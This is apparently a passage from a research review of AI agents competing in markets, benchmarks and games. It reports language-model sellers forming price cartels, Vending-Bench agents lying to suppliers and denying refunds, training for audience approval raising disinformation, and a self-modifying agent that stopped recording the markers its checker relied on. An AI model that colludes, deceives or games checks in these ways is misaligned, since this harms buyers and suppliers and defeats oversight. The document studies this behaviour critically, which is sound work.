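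With every model tested, sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices. Some also took turns winning the profitable trades or told another seller to sit out a round. One seller, running Claude Sonnet 4, congratulated the others on pushing the price from 66 to 83. Another model, o3, used the logs to score each game's illegality out of 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

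These scores measure attempts to collude better than they measure damage. The judge searched the logs for anti-competitive conduct, and the post doesn't compare prices with those in auctions without messages. The judge, o3, was also a contestant and scored 51%. Some of the conduct it flagged is hard to classify. When sellers couldn't message one another, one seller arranged with a buyer that the seller would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. This evades the sealed-bid format and may shut out other traders, but in most markets it is normal for a buyer and a seller to agree on a price.

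The agents' instructions may also have contributed. They described each agent as solely an execution algorithm and assigned wider strategy and risk to another system. This discourages an agent from considering anything except profit, though it doesn't permit price-fixing. Neither these agents nor Anthropic's revised their instructions between games, so both experiments show that models may propose cartels from the start, as some did when running simulated vending machines.

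### Which conditions break it

Keppo and colleagues argue that tacit collusion depends on sellers being alike in ways that real firms rarely are. Their agents ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 periods per run. "Patient" agents were instructed to value each period's profit at 95% of the previous one's, while "short-sighted" agents valued only the current period's profit. The researchers repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each.

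| Two sellers | Price relative to competitive level, DeepSeek-R1 | Price relative to competitive level, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One can't see the rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Patient agent against fixed Q-learning program | +2% | – |
| Patient agent against Q-learning program that keeps learning | +8% | – |
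| 32-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, both patient | +21% | – |

The markup disappeared with both models only when both sellers were short-sighted. Differences between the sellers cut the markup by about half or more with DeepSeek-R1, but with GPT-5-mini prices were 2.00 and 2.09, still above the monopoly price. Pairing a large model with a small one hardly lowered prices, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model set a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

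Keppo and colleagues conclude that a Q-learning opponent prevents sustained coordination entirely. Their test requires the sellers' prices to stay within 5% of each other for 100 periods, which a program that keeps jumping between prices is bound to fail. With the opponent that kept learning, the markup was slightly larger than when one seller couldn't see the other's prices, a condition they rate as medium collusion. For runs that never settled, they also report only the lower of the two final prices, which makes the markup look smaller.

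They also tested three, four and five patient sellers, but their percentages for these markets understate the collusion because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market, and Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers in the same market. The table below applies the same demand formula to each case.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Markup as published | Markup over correct competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly price |
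|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

With three sellers, prices reached the full monopoly level. With four, the markup over the competitive price was about the same as with two. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the cheapest of them charged about 15% more than the competitive price. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, as theory predicts, but did not eliminate it.

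The choice of model may matter more than the number of sellers. Lee ran markets with four sellers for 200 periods, 20 times for each combination of models, using each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning. Lee measures collusion with an index from Calvano and colleagues,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at competitive prices and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 therefore means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Four sellers running Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.79, and four running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.72. DeepSeek's model averaged 0.24.

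GPT-5-nano averaged −0.15, mostly because its sellers priced too high rather than because they competed fiercely. Their average price drifted to 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and they lost customers who chose to buy nothing. In 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, the sellers similarly stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Such prices hurt buyers and sellers alike, so a regulator who looked only for excess profits would miss them.

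Mixing models from different companies did not reliably help customers. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more successfully than either model did in a market of its own, with an index of 0.92. The market with one seller from each company averaged 0.02, close to competition. Markets with two GPT sellers rarely settled, but their prices were not always low, averaging 2.06 when the market also had two Gemini sellers.

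Lee's results also cast doubt on the idea that punishment keeps prices high. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, a fourth that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. Yet after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the period after a rival newly undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most. Gemini sellers, which had driven the price up, earned the least of the three models that colluded.

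An agent that kept revising its strategy could discover that undercutting such rivals is profitable. Repeated updates might then lower prices, at least until the rivals also learned to respond.

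## Training models on success against rivals

Most of the bidders and sellers described so far kept what they learned in notes or instructions, where a person could read it. Suppose the developer of the accounting-software agent instead trains the underlying model on the sales conversations that won an order. The habit of promising four weeks would remain even if the developer cleared the agent's memory and replaced its prompt. Other agents running on the same weights might pick it up too, even those that never sell anything. Nobody could read the habit in a line of text, because training would have spread it over millions of small changes to the numbers inside the network. The developer could go back to an earlier copy of the weights, but would lose everything else the model had learned since.

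Training can also reinforce behavior that didn't contribute to success. An agent might win an order because it explained the price clearly, but also promise a delivery date the firm couldn't meet. Training the model to reproduce that conversation makes both behaviors more likely.

### Three contests for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win an audience's approval makes it less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately for three jobs. A sales agent wrote a pitch from the Amazon description of an electronics product, a campaign agent wrote a short speech from a political candidate's biography, and an influencer agent wrote a post about a news article. Each job had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

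The designers of this experiment instructed the agents to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts. Any false claim therefore broke the instructions, which makes it a clearer case of an unspecified strategy than most of the lies in the Bidding Arena.

GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a disappointed Shakespearean actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not tell invented details from real ones.

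For each training text, the model wrote two messages, each preceded by some private reasoning, and the audience voted. In the first of two training methods, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model learned to reproduce the winning message m_y and the reasoning behind it, given the source text a. Training minimised

L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)],

where π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to a text. The losing message was discarded. The second method, text feedback (TFB), also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 characters had thought:

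L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − E[Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m_1, m_2)],

with t_i for the thoughts of character i. The idea was that a written reaction shows which parts of a message worked, whereas a vote covers the whole message at once.

El and Zou left each original weight matrix W unchanged and trained a small addition to it, giving W′ = W + 2BA, where A and B are thin matrices. Removing the addition would restore the original model.

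Both messages in a training pair came from the same model, so the rival during training was only an alternative draft. Only in testing did the trained model compete against another model, its untrained version, with the audience choosing between them. Each model went through the training data once, and no opponent adapted to it. Like the Bidding Arena, the experiment therefore measures one round of updating, though a much larger one.

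### Gains in success and changes in conduct

El and Zou report success as the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeds 50%. A gain of 6.3 means that the trained model won 56.3% of choices and the untrained model 43.7%. To measure misconduct, they had GPT-4o read each message with its source text and answer a yes-or-no question about the message.

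| Conduct | Model | Gain in success (RFT / TFB) | Rate before | After RFT | After TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | +0.1 / +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | +6.3 / +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | +2.4 / +3.0 | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | +4.2 / +4.9 | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | +2.4 / +3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
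| | Llama | +4.2 / +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | +2.8 / +2.4 | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | +2.8 / +2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten rows. The largest rise was in Qwen's social-media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the post written after text-feedback training put the number at 80. In the sales contest, a pitch for a watch case mentioned no material before training. The pitch mentioned "high-quality materials" after RFT and soft silicone after text-feedback training, although the product description doesn't mention silicone.

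The best-known figures from the study are relative increases, and two of the three sets mix results from different trained models. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales by Llama after RFT with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing by Llama after TFB. After RFT, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. Only the social-media figures (7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour) all come from one trained model.

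Some of the relative increases also rest on very few messages. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two runs it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other run, which flagged 18 before and 28 after. By a simple calculation of sampling error, Qwen's rise in social-media disinformation is the only increase in the table clearly too large to be chance, though the others are more convincing together than individually.

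Misconduct can't have contributed much to the gains in sales. Llama's flagged pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points after TFB, so even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.32 points of a 5.9-point gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about half after RFT while its sales barely changed, and Llama's social-media posts became more popular as their disinformation fell. The false claims look more like a side effect of training than the reason it worked. Populism is a possible exception, since Qwen's increase of about three points was as large as its gain in votes.

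The questions GPT-4o was asked also limit what can be concluded from the rates. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source text. This test catches the altered death toll, but it would also catch a correct figure the model already knew, and it misses false statements without numbers. The populism question asked whether a speech used charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people". El and Zou treat such language as misalignment because it oversimplifies and divides, but a quarter of the speeches contained it before any training, and many human candidates use it. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for each of four questions, and on 16 of 20 for the fifth, which covered unsafe encouragement.

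El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Success rose again, in most cases by more than before. Misrepresentation and populism also rose in every comparison, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Social-media disinformation fell in three of the four trained models but rose by 77.4% in the fourth, Qwen after TFB. The kinds of misconduct a model picks up therefore seem to depend a good deal on the audience it is trained to please.

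The sales gain also appeared with real people. Shown 49 pairs of pitches, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. El and Zou overstate the certainty of this result by treating the 925 choices as independent, although 19 people judged each pair. The test doesn't show that people fall for the false claims, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained any.

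The study most needs a control group of models trained on a randomly chosen draft instead of the winner. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on their own coding problems, with no audience or rival involved, so self-training alone may cause some of the increase here. El and Zou also tested each model only on the job it had trained for, so their results don't show whether a model trained to sell would become less truthful about other subjects, such as medicine. Emergent misalignment shows that such carry-over can happen, but it usually takes training data that is bad throughout, and nearly all the pitches here were honest.

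### Vending-Bench and its Arena

Evidence on much larger models comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. The model starts with $500 and pays daily fees. It finds suppliers and haggles with them by email, keeps the machine stocked, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers are dishonest, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed. The model's instructions are to "Do whatever it takes" to maximise the final balance.

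In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. Each agent knows that its rivals are AI systems, but human names hide which model is which. Customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, so cutting a price by one cent can take most of a rival's sales. Agents can report misconduct to management. TechRepublic writes that in the July 2026 round, every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and that nothing further happened.

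The models' weights do not change during a run. The agent updates a record of events and its notes, because a year of trading is more text than a model can process at once. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and had made this a written policy. A saved rule like this can turn a single lapse into a habit. The Arena therefore shows how agents adapt within a run and the effects of any earlier training, but not what would happen if a company trained a model on the Arena's results.

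The table follows Anthropic's Claude models through 2026. The balances are averages from the single-player version.

| Model | Month | Final balance | Collusion with rivals | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | about $8,000 | price cartel | suppliers, customers and rivals |
| Opus 4.7 | April | $10,937 | price cartels | suppliers and customers |
| Opus 4.8 | May | $2,992 or $5,787 | price cartels, less often | none found |
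| Fable 5 | June | well below Opus 4.7 | started price cartels | a supplier |
| Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | joined and broke price truces | suppliers |
| Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | none | suppliers |

Opus 4.6 beat the other models of its time, and Futurism puts its nearest competitor, Gemini 3 Pro, at just under $5,500. It was also the first in this series to alarm its testers. Andon Labs' list of its tactics, quoted by Inc., included lying to suppliers about exclusivity, lying to customers about refunds and exploiting a desperate competitor. In the Arena, its cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* adds that it charged 75% more for Kit Kats when a rival ran out. That may be unattractive, but shopkeepers often raise prices legally during shortages, and it doesn't belong in the same category as forming a cartel or lying about refunds.

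### The training component that Anthropic removed

Opus 4.8 earned far less than Opus 4.7 and behaved much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes both differences to a change in training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in holding its own against adversarial agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. The new model earned less because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

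This is the closest thing to direct evidence that training a leading model to succeed against others can make it dishonest. It comes from the company that trained the model, which had no obvious reason to invent the problem. But Anthropic doesn't describe the training tasks or their rewards, and it reports no comparison of two models that differ only in the business training. Opus 4.8 also differed from its predecessor in other ways. Honesty improved sharply in several other tests, including how truthfully the model reported on its own coding work, and Anthropic doesn't attribute those gains to the lack of that training.

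Anthropic's account fits much of what Andon Labs saw. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership" upgrade. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. It is unknown how much of that bargaining success depended on lies. If most of it came from patience and checking suppliers' claims, a developer might be able to train the skill without the dishonesty. Anthropic reports that it is working on this.

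Poor record-keeping also caused part of the fall in earnings. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 at two settings for how much it reasons before acting. At the maximum setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of events more than twice as often and lost details each time. It also rewrote one strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes.

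| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | 73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | 27% |

The drop at the high setting is probably the better estimate of how much the removed training had contributed, although it too reflects every other difference between the two models.

Results from Anthropic's tests with prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) were mixed on whether Opus 4.8 had become easier to manipulate in general. When the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, single attacks on agents operating a computer succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7. In web browsing, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5%, compared with 40.0% against Opus 4.7), but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put the older model at a disadvantage.

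Removing the training didn't end price-fixing either. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it, decided that the rules didn't forbid collusion, agreed to the scheme and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they left a cartel. When it rejected a scheme, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of punishment. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on the ground that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that behaves well because it expects a penalty may behave worse once it concludes that there isn't one. Anthropic lists a growing habit of speculating about graders as the most concerning trend in Opus 4.8's training, but found little sign that the habit affected the model's outward behaviour.

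### Fable 5, Opus 5 and later models

Deception returned with Fable 5, twelve days after Opus 4.8's release. The model invented a rival quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 proposed every cartel that formed. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

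Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs cautiously suggests that the model's limits may depend more on how easy an offence is to detect than on how much harm it does. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished last of the three.

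Opus 5 earned a record $11,182 in July, which Andon Labs' leaderboard lists as its single-player average, though TechRepublic presents it as the competition result. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed dates the round to 24 July, one day before Anthropic described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

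Opus 5 broke eleven price truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts don't include how many truces each model entered, so they can't show which was the least reliable partner. In one of the truces Sol broke, all three models were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

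Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 little money, and Andon Labs' figures suggest that a model didn't need to do it to win. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Matching Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more per run, or 1.5% of its final balance.

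In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 deceived suppliers but formed no cartels. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games. Opus 5.5 earned 12% less against rivals than alone, Grok 4.7 earned 25% less, and GPT-6 Sol earned 27% less.

### Competition, the instruction or earlier training

Some of the misconduct doesn't require competitors. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds when it ran the only machine in the simulation, and a model can lie to a supplier with or without rivals. Cartels and broken truces do require rivals, so competition widened the range of possible misconduct, but the results don't show that it made the models lie more to suppliers or customers. To show that, Andon Labs would need to count the same kinds of lies in simulations with and without rivals, month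 by month to see whether they increased during a run.

The instruction to do whatever it takes permits lying, so most of the Arena's deception doesn't count as unspecified, unlike the false claims in El and Zou's experiment. But the instruction can't explain why some models misbehave and others don't. Blockchain.News's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in the comparison, though Andon Labs' later finding that GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel lends it some support. Rerunning the simulation without the instruction, or with an explicit ban on deception, would show how much the instruction contributes.

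The remaining explanation is that the models themselves differ, most likely because of their earlier training. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had the same task and largely the same tools, and Anthropic can name a training component that one had and the other lacked. The evidence that training explains the differences is weaker for the other models. Outsiders don't know what changed between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The opponents also changed from round to round, so a model that formed no cartels may have met no opponent willing to join one.

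Earlier training can also affect the results by teaching a model about the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Andon Labs' November run of Claude Fable 5.2. The model recalled from the benchmark's published paper that each product had fixed base sales and price sensitivity. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions, and it suspected that its trading partners weren't real. It bargained weakly, missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and finished twelfth.

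## Programs and agents that attack rivals' code

When an agent writes a program to compete in its place, a person can inspect, rerun or delete that code, unlike a habit trained into a model's weights. Evolving the code is simple. A language model proposes a change, the new version runs against opponents, and it replaces the old one if it scores better. Suppose the accounting-software firm had a program for setting discounts. A model could rewrite it a thousand times overnight and test each version against a copy of the rival's program. By morning the firm would have a program that beat the rival's, though perhaps nobody would know why.

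### Warriors in Core War

Kumar and colleagues evolved programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory, a loop of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The computer runs one instruction per warrior in turn. Because it does not distinguish code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or its own. A warrior's thread dies when it executes a fatal instruction, and the warrior loses when it has no threads left. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent before attacking.

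In a battle among N warriors that lasts T time steps, warrior i scores

F_i = Σ_τ (N/T) × A_i,τ / Σ_j A_j,τ

where A_i,τ is 1 if the warrior is alive at step τ and 0 if it isn't. Two warriors that both survive to the end score 1 each. If one of them dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5, so a warrior gains both by lasting and by killing its rival early.

The search for a better warrior uses a grid as its archive. One axis is the number of processes a warrior starts, the other is how much memory it touches, and each cell holds the best warrior found so far with that combination. The system picks a warrior from the grid at random, has GPT-4.1 mini rewrite it, and tests the result in battle. The new version is stored in the cell that matches its behavior if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring warrior. Weak but unusual designs therefore survive, and some of them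 later lead to strong ones. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the warriors fought worse, especially in later rounds.

The model received the rules of the game and the program it was rewriting, but not the program's results in battle. It made plausible changes, and the battles determined which programs were kept, so this is an almost pure case of selection without learning.

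Each round ends with a champion, which joins the list of opponents for the next round. The champion of round t is the warrior that does best on average, over random starting positions, against every earlier one:

w_t = argmax over w of E[Fitness(w; {w_0, …, w_(t−1)})]

The older champions never change. As the list grows, each new opponent makes up a smaller share, so the pressure to change weakens from round to round.

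### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, with 1,000 rewrites against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these, 283 lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but each had a warrior evolved specifically against it. The average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human-written ones. Evolution could nearly always produce a warrior that matched a known, unchanging opponent, but that warrior usually failed against others. By comparison, warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average.

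The full version of the method started from 96 different human-written warriors and ran for many rounds. To measure how general the champions were, Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human-written warriors, and the average share they beat or tied rose over the rounds. One champion, chosen as an example, beat 80.1% and tied another 4.4%. When each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, the runs produced many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Making new warriors face ten past champions instead cut the number of cycles by 77%.

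Champions from separate runs also behaved more alike over time, doing well and badly against the same opponents, though their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence in behaviour is weak and shows up only when many runs are combined, and at the observed rate it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Even so, checking a program's code against that of a known harmful program could miss one that behaves similarly but is written differently.

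Source code carries some information about behaviour. Kumar and colleagues converted each warrior's code into a list of numbers with a standard text-embedding model, then fitted a linear formula to predict how general the warrior would be. On warriors outside the fitted data, the formula accounted for less than half of the variation in generality (R² = 0.461), but it could still help to decide which programs to test first.

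Crashing the opponent is the object of Core War and the score rewards it directly, so none of the fighting counts as an unspecified strategy. The experiment shows that in an arms race, where programs must beat a growing set of rivals, they become better attackers in general. It can't show whether a program with some other purpose, such as setting discounts, would evolve towards attacking its rivals. The nearest thing to an unspecified strategy is that the model's programs exploited edge cases in the simulator, for instance by making numbers grow until they were astronomically large. Kumar and colleagues had to add protections to the simulator to prevent this. They don't report that these exploits won any battles, whereas crashing the other players' programs did bring wins in the tic-tac-toe contest.

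### Coding agents in tournaments

An agent that can study its defeats should have better reasons for its changes than one that rewrites its code blindly. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran 1,680 tournaments among eight models in six games, including poker, a tank battle and Core War. Each tournament had two players and 15 rounds. Before each round, each agent had up to 30 turns to edit its code. The two programs then competed, and both agents received the full logs. An agent kept no memory of earlier rounds except the code and notes it had saved in its own files.

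The agents were poor at working out why they had lost. GPT-5, acting as judge, found that for every model except the two Claude models, more than 65% of rounds contained edits with no basis in the logs or in any test. Agents often drew conclusions from the opening lines of one log, which didn't reach the decisive moment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest player overall, made unsupported claims about the cause of a loss in more than 17% of rounds, and in 46% of rounds in one grid survival game. In 56% of rounds it checked whether its changes worked, compared with about a fifth of rounds for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

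The update loop's insight z_k was often wrong. A model's programs also grew less alike from round to round, even when it faced the same opponent in the same game. Some of this change was probably guesswork, though an observer might mistake it for adaptation to a rival. Such guesswork could lead an agent to almost any strategy, including a harmful one, but competition wouldn't be directing it. These were 2025 models, and they lost every round to an expert's program. Newer models probably misread their logs less often, given how well Opus 5.5 did in the Tsinghua games.

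In one variant, three of the models played Core War with a copy of the opponent's code from the previous round. At that time, at least, being able to read a rival's code did not mean a model could find its weak point. GPT-5 opened the copy in only 12.8% of rounds, yet its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, to 74.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds and did slightly worse than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened it in about half of rounds, and its share of wins fell by 5.5 percentage points.

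The main results of *CodeClash* describe no collusion or cheating. The agents had little reason to collude, since two players were competing for the same win. A six-player version of Core War gave them more opportunity to form alliances, but Yang and colleagues leave the study of coalitions to later work. The lead changed in 48.4% of the six-player rounds, compared with 18.2% of the two-player rounds.

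### Programs that read each other

In *CodeClash*, the agent reads the rival's code between rounds. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the agent's program also receives the opponent's source code as input before playing ten turns of a game. The agents then see each other's programs and the results, and rewrite their own programs for the next round, for ten rounds in all. One game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other, players collect coins on a grid, and taking the opponent's coins hurts the opponent more than it benefits the taker.

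A third of the agents were told to deceive when it helped, including by writing misleading code. They tried to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's previous program more often than the other agents did, and only they regularly wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. They didn't earn much more than their opponents. Agents told only to maximise their score also tried to exploit weaknesses, alternating between attack and defence, though they had no instruction to deceive. Looking for an opponent's weaknesses is ordinary play in a game like this, and it harms nobody outside the game.

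Code that misleads a capable reader may be hard to write. In a separate test, models read 239 prisoner's dilemma programs and predicted whether each would cooperate on all ten turns with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted correctly about 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive class names were hidden, and about 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled.

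Reading a rival's code can also make collusion easier. In the earlier table of low and high prices, a seller that undercuts earns 10 instead of 8, and only the threat of later punishment deters it. Suppose each seller publishes a pricing program that charges the high price only if the other program will do the same. A seller that switches to an undercutting program then immediately faces a low price and earns 5 instead of 8. The high price therefore holds even in a single round, without later punishment and however little the sellers care about the future.

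*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim −1. One of the paper's programs cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two copies of this program play each other, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. The program can't be exploited, because it can't prove that an opponent will cooperate if that opponent would defect.

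Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds with above-average payoffs spread. When programs had full access to each other's code, every sampled population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. They then limited the information programs had about their opponents, on a transparency scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). When programs learned about opponents from their behaviour and required 80% confidence to cooperate, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that required only 50% confidence reached full cooperation at 0.14, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

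Duclaux and colleagues call this cooperation collusion because they are considering agents meant to check one another, but two honest traders could use the same device to keep a bargain. The result also comes from a small library of fixed programs, and no language model chose among them. It therefore shows that an incentive to cooperate exists, not that language models tend to act on it. None of these studies reports language-model agents writing programs that collude at an outsider's expense.

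A program that plays a game can sometimes reach the simulation's data, and so may be able to change the game itself. In standard reinforcement learning, a player sends the simulation only its chosen action. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes model-written programs for multi-agent games that exploited this access. The finding comes from an adversarial analysis, a deliberate search for weaknesses, so it is better evidence of what such code can do than of what models usually write.

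### Gaming a check without rivals

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, defeated a check although it was not competing against anyone. The problem began when the agent sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the agent produced a log of successful tests that had never run, then later took that log as proof that its changes worked. Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking. But Zhang and colleagues found that the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to do it when its input became very long, which sounds more like a malfunction than a way of raising its score.

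The next case is a clearer example of reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to stop itself from making up tool calls. Whenever a tool actually ran, the agent's code added special markers to the record. A checking program deducted points if those markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call. A perfect score was 2.

Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, which included removing invented results from its output. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped recording the markers that the checker looked for, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

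It is less certain that the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a more structured log format, and the agent couldn't see the checking program. A careless reorganisation that accidentally defeated the check would have earned the same score, and selection would have kept it too. But Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see how the check worked, which suggests that some of them did it deliberately.

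The researchers caught the problem because the system keeps every version of the code and a person can trace each change. Ren and colleagues list several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A reviewer would have much less time to notice a similar edit made during a task.

### The turf war

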